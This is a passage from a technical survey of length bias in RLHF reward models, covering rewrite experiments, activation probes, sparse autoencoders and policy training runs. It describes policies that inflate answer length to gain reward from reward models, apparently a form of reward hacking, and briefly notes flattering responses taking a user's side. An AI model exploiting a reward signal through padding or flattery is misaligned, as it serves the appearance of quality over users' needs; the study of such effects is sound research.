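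The reward models' scores may be roughly flat over the usual range of lengths and fall beyond it, as they would with a bounded length preference. Or the rewrites may have a laboured style that ordinary long solutions lack, and the models may give lower rewards to that style.

Testing only two lengths can't show whether a reward model's curve has a peak. Suppose a solution scores 2 at 171 words and 1 at 477 words. The reward could fall steadily between those points, or it could climb to 3 at 250 words and then drop. Its behavior beyond 477 words is unknown. The experiment is still good evidence that some reward models do not have an unbounded length preference, at least on arithmetic problems up to that length.

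### Why asking for more detail changes the content

A common way to vary length is to ask a language model for a concise or a detailed answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* did this with GPT-4 and had ten reward models score the results. The average reward was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for answers written without either instruction and 4.09 for detailed ones. All ten models put the three kinds of answer in the same order, which the paper interprets as length bias.

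But the prompt for detailed answers asked GPT-4 to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly, so those answers should contain more substance. Human judges also agreed with the reward models. When they compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, they chose the concise answer 10.8% of the time and the detailed answer 61.6%. People may have a length bias too, but a reward model with no length bias could have produced the same ranking.

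In nine of the ten models, reward rose less from ordinary to detailed answers than from concise to ordinary ones. This resembles a curve levelling off, which is consistent with both a bounded preference for length and diminishing returns from added substance.

A medical benchmark shows that such prompts add content. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two language models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 800 to 2,500 for the other. An automated grader scored each answer by the share of available points it earned on a checklist written by physicians. The score rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters.

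The grader gives points only for meeting specific criteria, so padding should earn nothing unless the grader makes mistakes. The longer answers probably scored better because they met more of the criteria. The researchers note that the slope combines the effects of length and content. If a reward model's scores rise by a similar amount under similar prompts, they may reflect the same improvement.

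In another experiment, *Explaining Length Bias* separated length from content more cleanly by copying each of GPT-4's answers three times. This tripled the answers' length but left their information mass unchanged. The paper measures information mass as conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of information in an answer given the question. With GPT-4 as the judge, the copies won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did worse than the originals, although their information mass was similar.

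These results are evidence against an unbounded length preference in GPT-4, since tripling the length did not help. However, GPT-4 was an AI judge here, not a reward model trained to output a single score. The repetition was also obvious, so a judge could penalise an answer that appears three times in a row and still favour one that takes three sentences to make a one-sentence point.

### Rewrites that are meant to keep the meaning

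Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to control content more strictly. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen answers with filler sentences, redundant phrases and repeated points, and shorten answers by removing these. It also paraphrased and changed the format. In a second set of rewrites, GPT-4o-mini changed the content, for example by removing details or replacing one fact with another, but kept the length about the same. Kim and colleagues divided all answers into five length bins of roughly equal size and treated answers in the same bin as equally long.

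Kim and colleagues then looked for cases where changing an answer's length reversed a preference. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-token answer 2.4 and a 120-token answer 2.0. GPT-4o-mini shortens the first answer to about 120 tokens while trying to keep its meaning, and the new version scores 1.7. The preference has flipped, because the other answer now scores higher. They made several such rewrites for each pair and called the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. By this test, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased.

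That figure comes from pairs that Kim and colleagues selected because the preferred answer was clearly longer. Length bias was most likely in such pairs, so the figure doesn't mean that length decides half of all preferences. A preference also flips easily when the two answers have similar scores. If one answer leads by 0.1, any rewrite that lowers its reward by 0.2 will reverse the preference, even if the drop has nothing to do with length.

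It is also unclear whether a trained reward model produced the scores. The paper names the scoring model as OpenLLaMA-3B, but elsewhere lists OpenLLaMA-3B as a base model, separate from a version trained as a reward model. If the base model scored the pairs, the flips are weak evidence about trained reward models.

The check on meaning was weak too. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise rewrites that preserved the content, but they trained it on the same rewrites and labelled each one by whether it was intended to preserve the content. The classifier could therefore learn to recognise types of edit without learning to tell whether an edit had preserved the meaning. It accepted more than 99% of the rewrites intended to preserve content. One published example was supposed only to repeat points already in the answer, but it added a claim about a singer's "enduring popularity and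 influence".

Full retraining on these pairs reduced the preference for longer answers. Kim and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred an answer at least two length bins shorter than its rival. A standard reward model matched 24.9% of those votes, and full retraining raised this to 49.3%. With a lighter form of training, which updates only small added components, the figure was 24.8%.

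Agreement of 49.3% is still no better than a coin flip. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%, the model's average accuracy was 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after. As with the balanced WebGPT data, a model that recognises little about quality can appear free of length bias. A more convincing result would show a reward model that judges quality well and still does so after the length bias is removed.

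### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites a response to change its length, it tends to correct spelling, grammar and formatting too, even if it preserves the meaning. Reward models often give higher scores to tidier text, so comparing the original with its rewrite mixes the effect of length with the effect of tidying.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a short answer, GPT-4o first lengthens it and then shortens the lengthened version. The effect of length is the difference between those two rewrites:

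effect = reward(lengthened version) − reward(lengthened version after shortening).

For a long answer, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. The formula again subtracts the reward of the shorter rewrite from that of the longer one, and it doesn't use the original's reward. GPT-4o has rewritten both texts being compared, so if it corrects typos in both, the resulting gain in reward cancels out.

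One of the paper's examples is a short, informal answer about how first-person shooter games developed, written without capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, the lengthened version 0.155, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened 0.147. The estimated effect of extra length is 0.038 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but only 0.007 when the two rewrites are compared. Most of the apparent gain from length remained after GPT-4o shortened the answer again.

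The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples of this kind with their rewards. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer text scores higher in five cases and lower in three, with an average difference of 0.002. Eight examples are too few for a reliable estimate of length bias, but they show that the side effects of rewriting can be much larger than the effect under study.

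Reber and colleagues also tested the method with a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because the length of a film review should have little effect on whether it reads as positive. They then selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger and larger effect of length. Estimates from a single rewrite drifted below zero, while estimates from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

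On real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they rewrote answers twice than when they simply compared longer answers with shorter ones. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model trained to reduce several biases, including length bias, and found less improvement on length with rewriting than with the simple comparison.

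The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it lengthens or shortens an answer, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the answer's length or other features. The first assumption is doubtful for length. The rewriter was told to change only an answer's length, but it's easiest to lengthen an answer by adding facts and to shorten one by removing them. These side effects are opposite rather than the same, so they don't cancel. If an added fact raises the reward by 0.3 points and the extra words lower it by 0.2, the method estimates that length raises the reward by 0.1, although length itself lowers it.

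RATE treats length as a choice between "longer" and "shorter", so it can't trace a curve. Its separate estimates for answers that start short and answers that start long could still provide a hint of one. If the reward peaks in between, extra length should raise the reward of short answers and lower the reward of long ones. Reber and colleagues plot both estimates for several reward models but don't use them to look for a peak.

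### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

Another approach avoids rewriting the answer altogether. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, a 2026 conference paper, train reward models on comparisons between two prompts for the same answer. One is the original prompt, and the other adds a length requirement. The usual formula then becomes

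P(prompt 1 suits the answer better than prompt 2) = sigmoid(r(prompt 1, answer) − r(prompt 2, answer)).

The answer is identical in both cases, so its content can't explain a difference in reward. Cai and colleagues combine these comparisons with ordinary preference pairs and report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions. They also find that standard training on length instructions works quickly, but that the model then tends to prioritize length over quality.

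This shows that a reward model can learn to treat length as part of the request. It doesn't show what an ordinary reward model has learned. Making the same comparison with an ordinary model would be misleading, because ordinary training doesn't determine the constant added to all scores for a given prompt. If such a model gives an answer 2 points under a plain prompt and 1 point when the prompt also asks for fewer than 100 words, the drop may come entirely from the difference between the two prompts' constants.

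A fairer test scores the same short and long answers under both prompts. Suppose the long answer leads by 1 point under the plain prompt and trails by 1.5 points when the prompt sets a length limit. Each prompt's constant is added to both answers' scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The 2.5-point change therefore shows that the instruction affects how the reward model scores the two answers relative to each other. If the model responded to length alone, the long answer would lead by 1 point under both prompts.

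### A test with several lengths

An experiment could trace the curve at fixed content by lengthening each answer in several steps. Starting with a 100-token answer, an experimenter would produce versions of 200, 400 and 800 tokens in each of four ways:

- adding new, relevant content
- expressing the same points in more words
- repeating sentences from the answer
- adding text that is correct but irrelevant to the question.

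The reward model scores all 13 versions, including the original, under the same prompt. The experimenter then subtracts the original's reward from the reward of each other version. Averaging these differences over many prompts gives four curves.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form. These predictions come from reasoning and are not experimental results.

| Explanation | New relevant content | Wordier phrasing | Repetition | Irrelevant text |
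|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded length preference | Rises throughout | Rises throughout | Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
| Bounded length preference | Rises to the peak length, then flat or falling | Same shape | Same shape | Same shape |
| Substance that runs out | Rises until there is nothing useful to add | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |
| Gathering or measurement | No bend where the original plot had one | No bend there | No bend there | No bend there |

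Wordier phrasing is the most informative of the four because it comes closest to changing length alone. Repetition and irrelevant text can lower the reward for reasons other than length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token but subtracts 5 points if it detects repetition. Repeating a 100-token answer to reach 200, 400 and 800 tokens would change its reward by −4, −2 and +2 points. An experiment that only doubled the answer would suggest that the model strongly penalizes length. Testing all three lengths reveals the length bonus, because the reward rises from each repeated version to the next.

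New relevant content will run out at different points for different questions. An answer about resetting a router can't fill 800 tokens usefully, but a comparison of two pension schemes easily could. The experiment should include both kinds of question to see whether the curve for new content levels off later for the pension comparison.

The experimenter should also vary the length of the original answer. Suppose wordier versions of a 100-token answer score best at 200 tokens. The reward model may give its highest scores to answers of about 200 tokens, or it may lower the score once padding exceeds half the text. With a 50-token original, the peak would stay at 200 tokens in the first case and move to 100 in the second. Longer originals help when testing high lengths. A 100-token answer stretched to 800 tokens will read very strangely, so a low score might reflect the strange prose and not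 the length. A 400-token answer needs only moderate padding to reach 800 tokens.

Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret. The baseline should be a paraphrase of the original at its original length, so that the rewriter has tidied every version. Someone who knows the subject should check that the wordier versions contain no new facts or errors. All versions should use the same formatting, end properly and fit within the reward model's input limit.

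The test doesn't need a very large sample because it compares versions of the same answer. If the difference in reward between the 400-token and 800-token versions has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, 200 prompts give a standard error of about 0.11. A fall of 0.3 points would then be nearly three standard errors. The test would be most useful on DeBERTa and the four newer models together, since they already differ at two lengths.

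## How length is represented inside a reward model

Rewriting an answer to change its length usually changes other things too. Researchers can instead edit the reward model's internal representation of the answer. Fein and colleagues found a component of this representation that differs between concise and wordy answers, removed it and scored the answers again. In an old reward model, this nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. In newer models, the effects were smaller and sometimes went in opposite directions, which suggests that these models represent more than one kind of length.

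### Length in the activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 entries. A typical reward model multiplies the last layer's activations at the final token by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results to get the reward.

Activations in language models carry a lot of information about length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict from a model's activations how many tokens of a summary it had written so far. The best predictions for Llama-2-7B came from its second layer and explained at least 95% of the variation. *LARFT* (2026) decoded the length of a finished response from the activations at its last token, where a reward model computes its score, and could do so even in shallow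 layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used a single linear layer to estimate how much text was still to come. All three papers studied models that write text, but reward models usually start out as such models and probably inherit the same information.

A reward model can contain information about length that doesn't affect its reward. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons (activations) that correlated with answer length in two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, and found most of them in early layers. They then fixed these neurons at their median values, along with neurons for four other features such as bold text. Among the pairs GRM labelled, the share in which it preferred the longer answer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. For FsfairX, the share barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%. Shinoda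 and colleagues suggest this is because they fixed far fewer neurons in FsfairX.

The search could also have missed the neurons that matter most for a curve that rises and then falls. It used a rank correlation, which finds neurons whose values mostly rise or mostly fall with length. A neuron that is most active around 250 tokens, and less active at shorter and longer lengths, could have a correlation near zero, even though a bounded length preference might depend on such neurons.

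### Finding and removing a length direction

A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. If a property increases along a straight line in that space, the direction of that line is called a linear direction for the property. A probe is a tool for finding or reading such a direction.

Fein and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe, built from the concise and wordy solutions to the same math problems. They took the last layer's activations h at the final token, averaged them within each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

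p = (mean h of wordy answers − mean h of concise answers) / (length of that difference).

To find how far an answer lies along this direction, multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of p and add the results. This number, written p·h, is the projection. The next step subtracts it from the activations:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p.

When α = 1, the value used for length, h_new has no component along the direction p. The reward model then computes the reward from h_new.

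Suppose there are only two activations. Concise answers average (1, 1) and wordy ones (4, 5), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The reward is twice the first activation minus the second. A concise answer at (2, 1) scores 3, and a wordy version of it at (5, 5) scores 5. Their projections onto p are 2 and 7. Subtracting 2p from the first point and 7p from the second puts both at (0.8, −0.6), where the reward is 2.2, so the wordy version no longer scores higher.

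If w is the list of reward weights, removing the direction changes the reward by

−(w·p)(p·h).

In the example, w·p is 0.4, so the wordy answer loses 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points. If w·p were zero, the activations would still encode length, but removing that information would not change the score.

Projection can also reduce the score an answer gets for its substance. Suppose an extra correct fact moves an answer's activations by (1, 0) and originally adds 2 points. Part of that move lies along p, so after the projection the same fact adds only 1.76 points. Lamparth and colleagues note that this way of removing a feature removes what is associated with it in the data, not specifically what it causes.

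### What happened to the rewards

The first test was whether a correct solution still beat an incorrect one after a rewrite made it wordier. The second column below gives the change in the correct solution's win rate, in percentage points. The other columns give correlations between reward and length.

| Reward model | Effect of wordy rewrite, before and after removal | Correlation on RewardBench 2, before and after | Correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval, before and after |
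|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2, +0.8 | 0.611, 0.067 | 0.168, 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0, −6.4 | 0.369, 0.441 | −0.061, −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5, −5.5 | 0.267, 0.305 | 0.134, 0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9, −3.1 | 0.296, 0.305 | 0.065, 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8, −3.0 | 0.465, 0.496 | 0.088, 0.041 |

Removing the direction lowered DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067 on the general questions of RewardBench 2, which is impressive because the direction came only from math solutions. In the four newer models, the correlation rose slightly. This may be the expected result, since these models penalised wordy math solutions and removing the direction should therefore raise the scores of long answers. Only the rise for AllenAI-Llama-8B was clearly larger than noise, and Fein and colleagues describe the change for Skywork-Llama-8B as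 not significant.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss, so their statistical test rules out only fairly large damage. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but guessing gives about 25% on this benchmark, so we can't tell much from its accuracy about whether the projection spared useful information.

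The last column of the table comes from best-of-64 selection with a new probe. To build it, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, then contrasted the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest. Removing the resulting direction cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on 512 other prompts. The average was 0.12 with the LOWESS correction, which subtracts a curve fitted to pooled answers.

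They also compared the answers that each reward model picked before and after the removal. For four of the models, the new picks won between 51.5% and 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won only 46.2%. That model had given slightly lower rewards to longer answers to the same prompt, and the projection may have removed some useful signal of quality.

On math problems, where software can check the answers, best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models, whose rewards barely tracked length on these problems to begin with, changed by 0.2 points or less.

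### More than one direction

Fein and colleagues tested whether a single direction captures the difference between wordy and concise solutions. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart using the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what was left. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random wordy solution above a random concise one, where 0.5 is guessing. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information that a linear classifier could use. The score fell less for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (from 1.000 to 0.770) and Skywork-Qwen-8B (from 1.000 to 0.655), which seem to encode the difference along several directions. The leftover directions may matter little for the reward, though, since removing just one had cut the penalty on wordy solutions in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B from 11.8 to 3.0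 points.

The two probes also seem to have found different directions. In the three Skywork models, removing the direction built from math rewrites tended to raise the rewards of long answers, so that direction had been lowering them. Removing the one built from the longest and shortest AlpacaEval answers weakened a positive correlation between reward and length, so it had been raising the rewards of longer answers. The tests used different answers, and a single direction could in principle have both effects, but two separate directions are the simpler explanation.

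This is plausible because both pairs of groups differ in more than length. The math rewrites were meant to add explanation, so they also differ from the originals in density and style. Among 64 answers from a small model, the longest may be repetitive or unfinished, and the shortest may be refusals.

Long and short responses can also differ in tone. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A probe built from long and short responses of this kind could pick up flattery as well as length.

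### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down more finely. It is a separate network that learns to convert a list of activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given text, and to reconstruct the original list from those features. Researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable property.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a network into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, computes the reward as

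r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where z is the strength of each feature at the final token and w is its learned weight. In a version based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at most 144 of about 49,000 features are active at once. The difference in reward between two versions of an answer is then an exact sum of contributions from features that changed. If an 800-token version scores below a 250-token one, the largest negative terms show which features account for the drop.

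The features that Zhang and colleagues describe concern topics and safety, such as calculations, privacy and advice on committing crimes, and none concerns length. This is weak evidence that length plays no part, because GPT-4o named the features from examples of text that activated them. The published examples are mostly a sentence or two, too short to show how long the whole answer was.

The autoencoder was trained only on activations at the ends of sentences, usually at punctuation marks, because earlier research had found distinctive activation patterns there. This matters for experiments on length because cutting an answer short can also remove its final full stop, and the reward model may react to the missing punctuation. In the earlier Reddit summary example, the score jumped at the closing question mark. Comparing the features of the full and shortened answers could reveal such a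 reaction, which someone comparing only the rewards would attribute to length.

Sparse autoencoders can also be used to change a reward model's preferences. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted in Markdown (symbols that mark headings, lists and bold text) and one plain. The features that differed most consistently between the two versions were mainly in layers 1 to 3. Setting ten of them to zero raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer had the better formatting. The researchers mention verbosity as a possible extension but tested only formatting and politeness.

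Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each chosen layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. One Skywork model's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when the correct answer was better formatted and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% when the wrong answer was, so the subtraction had reversed the model's preference for formatting.

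They conclude that a sparse breakdown is necessary, but did not test projection. Subtraction shifts every answer by the same amount, even plain answers with no formatting to remove, while projection removes only each answer's component along the direction. The small losses from projecting out length suggest that a sparse breakdown isn't always needed.

### Plotting the length direction against length

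None of these experiments shows whether the length direction itself makes the reward rise and then fall as answers get longer. To test this, a researcher could lengthen each answer in steps, once with wordier phrasing and once with new relevant content. The researcher would then plot the direction's contribution to the reward, (w·p)(p·h), and the rest of the reward as separate curves against answer length.

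Fein and colleagues came close to this when they plotted how much the removal changed each reward on RewardBench 2 against answer length. If the reward is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, that change is the direction's contribution with the sign reversed. For DeBERTa, the removal lowered the reward more as answers got longer. For Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it raised the reward by an amount that grew roughly linearly with length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it had little effect up to about 2,000 characters and then raised the reward more. Fein and colleagues report no reversal and no levelling off for the longest answers. But the plots pool answers to many prompts, and longer answers may differ along the direction because they explain more.

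These results hint at one way a peak could arise in the newer models. The direction lowers the rewards of long answers, yet longer answers still score higher overall, so something else in the activations must be raising their rewards. If that increase levels off while the direction's penalty keeps growing, the total reward will rise and then fall. The proposed plot would show the two effects separately.

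| Contribution of the length direction | Rest of the reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Falls for long answers | Unbounded length preference, outweighed by penalties for other flaws |
| Rises, then levels off or falls | Roughly flat | Bounded length preference |
| Roughly flat | Rises, then falls | Substance that runs out, with long answers getting worse |
| Falls steadily | Rises, then levels off | Substance that runs out, plus a dislike of length |

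A contribution to the reward that falls as length increases needs careful interpretation, because a model may represent length along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text on curved surfaces. Families of sparse features divide up these surfaces, and each feature responds to its own range of character counts.

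Suppose two activations move around a circle as an answer grows, turning 90 degrees every 500 tokens. A probe built from 100-token and 250-token answers gives a projection of −0.23 at 100 tokens and 0.23 at 250. The projection peaks at 1 at 675 tokens and falls to 0.52 at 1,000, although the activations still distinguish longer answers from shorter ones. If the reward model gives this direction a positive weight, the reward from it will also peak at 675 tokens. The model would then have a real preference for longer answers up to a limit, without needing any information about repetition or substance.

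A researcher can detect this kind of bend by building separate probes for different ranges of length and comparing their directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. In the circle example, a probe built from 800-token and 1,000-token answers has a cosine of −0.65 with the first probe. If length lay along a straight line, the cosine would be 1. The same comparison would show whether the probes built from math rewrites and from AlpacaEval answers have different directions.

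A separate feature for repetition or rambling could also cause the fall. Looking for one requires pairs of answers of equal length, such as two 800-token versions of the same answer, one padded with repetition and the other extended with relevant content. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives a direction that length can't explain, though it may reflect missing substance as well as repetition. Comparing repetitive versions with ones padded by wordier phrasing would help separate the two.

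The last step is to remove the repetition direction and redraw the curve. Suppose the length direction contributes 1.0 to the reward at 250 tokens and 2.2 at 800, while the repetition direction contributes −0.1 and −2.0. The total falls from 0.9 to 0.2, but without the repetition direction it rises from 1.0 to 2.2, which would reveal a preference for length that was not visible in the original curve. If the two directions overlap, removing one also removes part of the other, so the researcher should check that the length contribution stays about the same.

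## What happens to length when a model is trained on the reward

If a reward model has an unbounded length preference, a policy trained on it should write longer and longer answers until something other than the reward stops it. If the preference is bounded, answers should move towards the peak length and stay there. These two outcomes can look alike in practice, because most training runs penalise the policy for diverging from the starting model and limit how much it can write. The clearest cases of answer length following a peak come from rewards that researchers wrote by hand, not from learned reward models.

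### When growth stops for other reasons

Take a reward that adds 0.01 points per token and depends on nothing else. Let the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), as the ideal policy does, moves the centre of the bell curve and leaves its width unchanged:

new average length = m + b · s² / β,

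where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the starting lengths and b is the bonus per token. With β = 0.1, the average becomes 450 tokens. The policy would stay there however long training went on, although the reward model would always score a longer answer higher.

The next example replaces the bonus with a bounded preference that peaks at 450 tokens. The reward falls with the square of the distance from the peak and is 1 point lower 100 tokens away. The table gives the average length under each ideal policy.

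| Penalty strength β | Bonus of 0.01 per token | Peak at 450 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 325 | 379 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 408 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 427 |
| 0.025 | 1,200 | 438 |

It would be hard to distinguish the two rewards from a single run with β = 0.1. Several runs with progressively weaker penalties could show the difference, because under the bonus, the growth in length doubles each time β halves, while under the bounded preference, length approaches 450. Even with weaker penalties, the policy stops short of the peak, so the length at which answers settle is not an estimate of the peak length.

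A limit on answer length can also make average length appear to peak. If every token adds reward and the policy can write at most 256 tokens, most answers end up near 256 and the average levels off just below that. A cluster of answers at the maximum length would reveal this. A run may also end while answers are still growing.

Growth in response length during training doesn't prove that the reward model prefers long answers, because the training algorithm can also cause it. Many recent runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that when the algorithm spreads the advantage evenly over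 an answer's tokens, training discourages a bad answer less if it is long. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer but −0.0025 in a 400-token one. For good answers, the same division favours short ones. In the paper's experiments, a simpler method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from correct ones. To attribute growth to the reward model, a study has to keep the algorithm the same and change the reward.

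### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues did this by replacing the reward model with the length-only formula given earlier:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target. An answer of half the target length gets 0.5, one at the target gets 1, and one of twice the target length gets 0. They set L to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD, values that they found let answers grow without becoming too long.

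The experiment compared the resulting policies with policies trained on ordinary reward models, and with a baseline that sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. Twelve simulated judges built on OpenAI models compared each method's answers with the starting policy's on 500 new prompts per dataset. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate.

| Training or selection | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
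|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Learned reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no penalty for leaving the starting model | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Training on the length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the measured gain. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone won 56% of its comparisons, and the model trained on the learned reward won 58%. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Both differences are well within the noise for 500 prompts, so a win rate of this size is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything besides length.

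Length alone doesn't explain the gain from length-only training. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively. A judge that favoured only longer text should have preferred those samples. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model matters. Repetitive filler would take the policy far from that model, so the penalty may push it to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. Dropping the penalty lowered the win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%.

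It is also hard to infer a peak from a policy's final length, as these runs with known peaks show. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, but the policy ended at 118 with the penalty and 167 without it. On RLCD the target was 120, and the policy without the penalty ended well past it, at 163, although the formula would have given shorter answers more reward. Perhaps training was unstable. Stack can't be used to check this, because its target of 250 was almost at the length limit.

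In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues kept the learned reward models and tripled the penalty. On WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, so the penalty strongly affected where growth stopped. On RLCD, the average barely changed, from 94 tokens to 97. A bounded preference could produce that stability, since the RLCD policy was far below the length limit and could write longer answers, as the length-only runs show. But two penalty strengths are too few to confirm this explanation, and reward still rose with length in the RLCD plots.

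Changing the reward model had clearer effects. On Stack, balancing the preference data by length had nearly removed the correlation between reward and length. Training a policy on that reward model shortened its answers from 203 tokens to 148, and it won 57% of comparisons with the policy trained on the standard reward model. On RLCD, where balancing had left the correlation almost intact, answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. The reward model was therefore responsible for much of the growth on Stack. The corrected reward models of Zhao and colleagues also led to shorter answers, with both best-of-8 and DPO.

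### Answers that doubled in length

Length can still grow a great deal with newer policies and reward models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts from a public chat arena. The reward was sigmoid(score of the answer − score of a reference answer), with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

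Length rose throughout the 400 training steps, and the final average was far below the training limit of 4,096 tokens. The run therefore shows no sign of a peak up to about 2,300 tokens. Like a curve that only rises, it doesn't show whether the preference for longer responses is unbounded.

The growth is surprising given the rewriting experiments. Fein and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, gave lower scores to wordier versions of correct mathematics solutions. A reward model can apparently penalise wordiness in mathematics and still lead a chat policy to write twice as much. Chat answers may gain reward from extra points, examples and headings, which make them longer.

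The extra length doesn't seem to have been necessary. The paper proposes a different reward, called group relative reward rescaling or GR3:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group),

where R is the original reward, between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. With GR3, the average answer stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose to 92.8, compared with 90.6 for standard training and 77.2 at the start. The judge on this benchmark makes no adjustment for length, so if anything it should have favoured the longer answers.

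A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fared worse with standard training. On AlpacaEval its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. With GR3 the answers averaged 859 tokens and the win rate rose to 44.1%.

GR3 penalizes length by dividing the reward, because subtracting a fixed amount per token would let a policy gain by writing less, however bad the answer. With α = 0.33, the paper's value for mathematics, halving an average-length answer with R = 0.9 raises its reward after division from 0.68 to 0.77. Halving a useless answer with R = 0.05 adds only 0.005.

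For chat, the paper used a much smaller α, 0.00133, at which halving a good answer's length raises its reward by less than 0.001. GRPO probably amplifies this difference. Late in training, most answers to a prompt may score far above the reference answer, so their rewards are all close to 1. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even a difference of 0.0005 can then decide which answers count as above average. This would also explain why answers in the GR3 run first grew and then shrank. That rise and fall happened over training and came from the added length term, so it is not evidence that the reward model's own curve has a peak.

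A run by Lamparth and colleagues shows how much the training setup matters. They used the same reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but with a penalty coefficient of 0.02 instead of 0.001 and a limit of 256 tokens instead of 4,096. Without any length correction, the average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. On its own, this run could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model had a peak near 200 tokens. The policies and prompts also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty and the limit.

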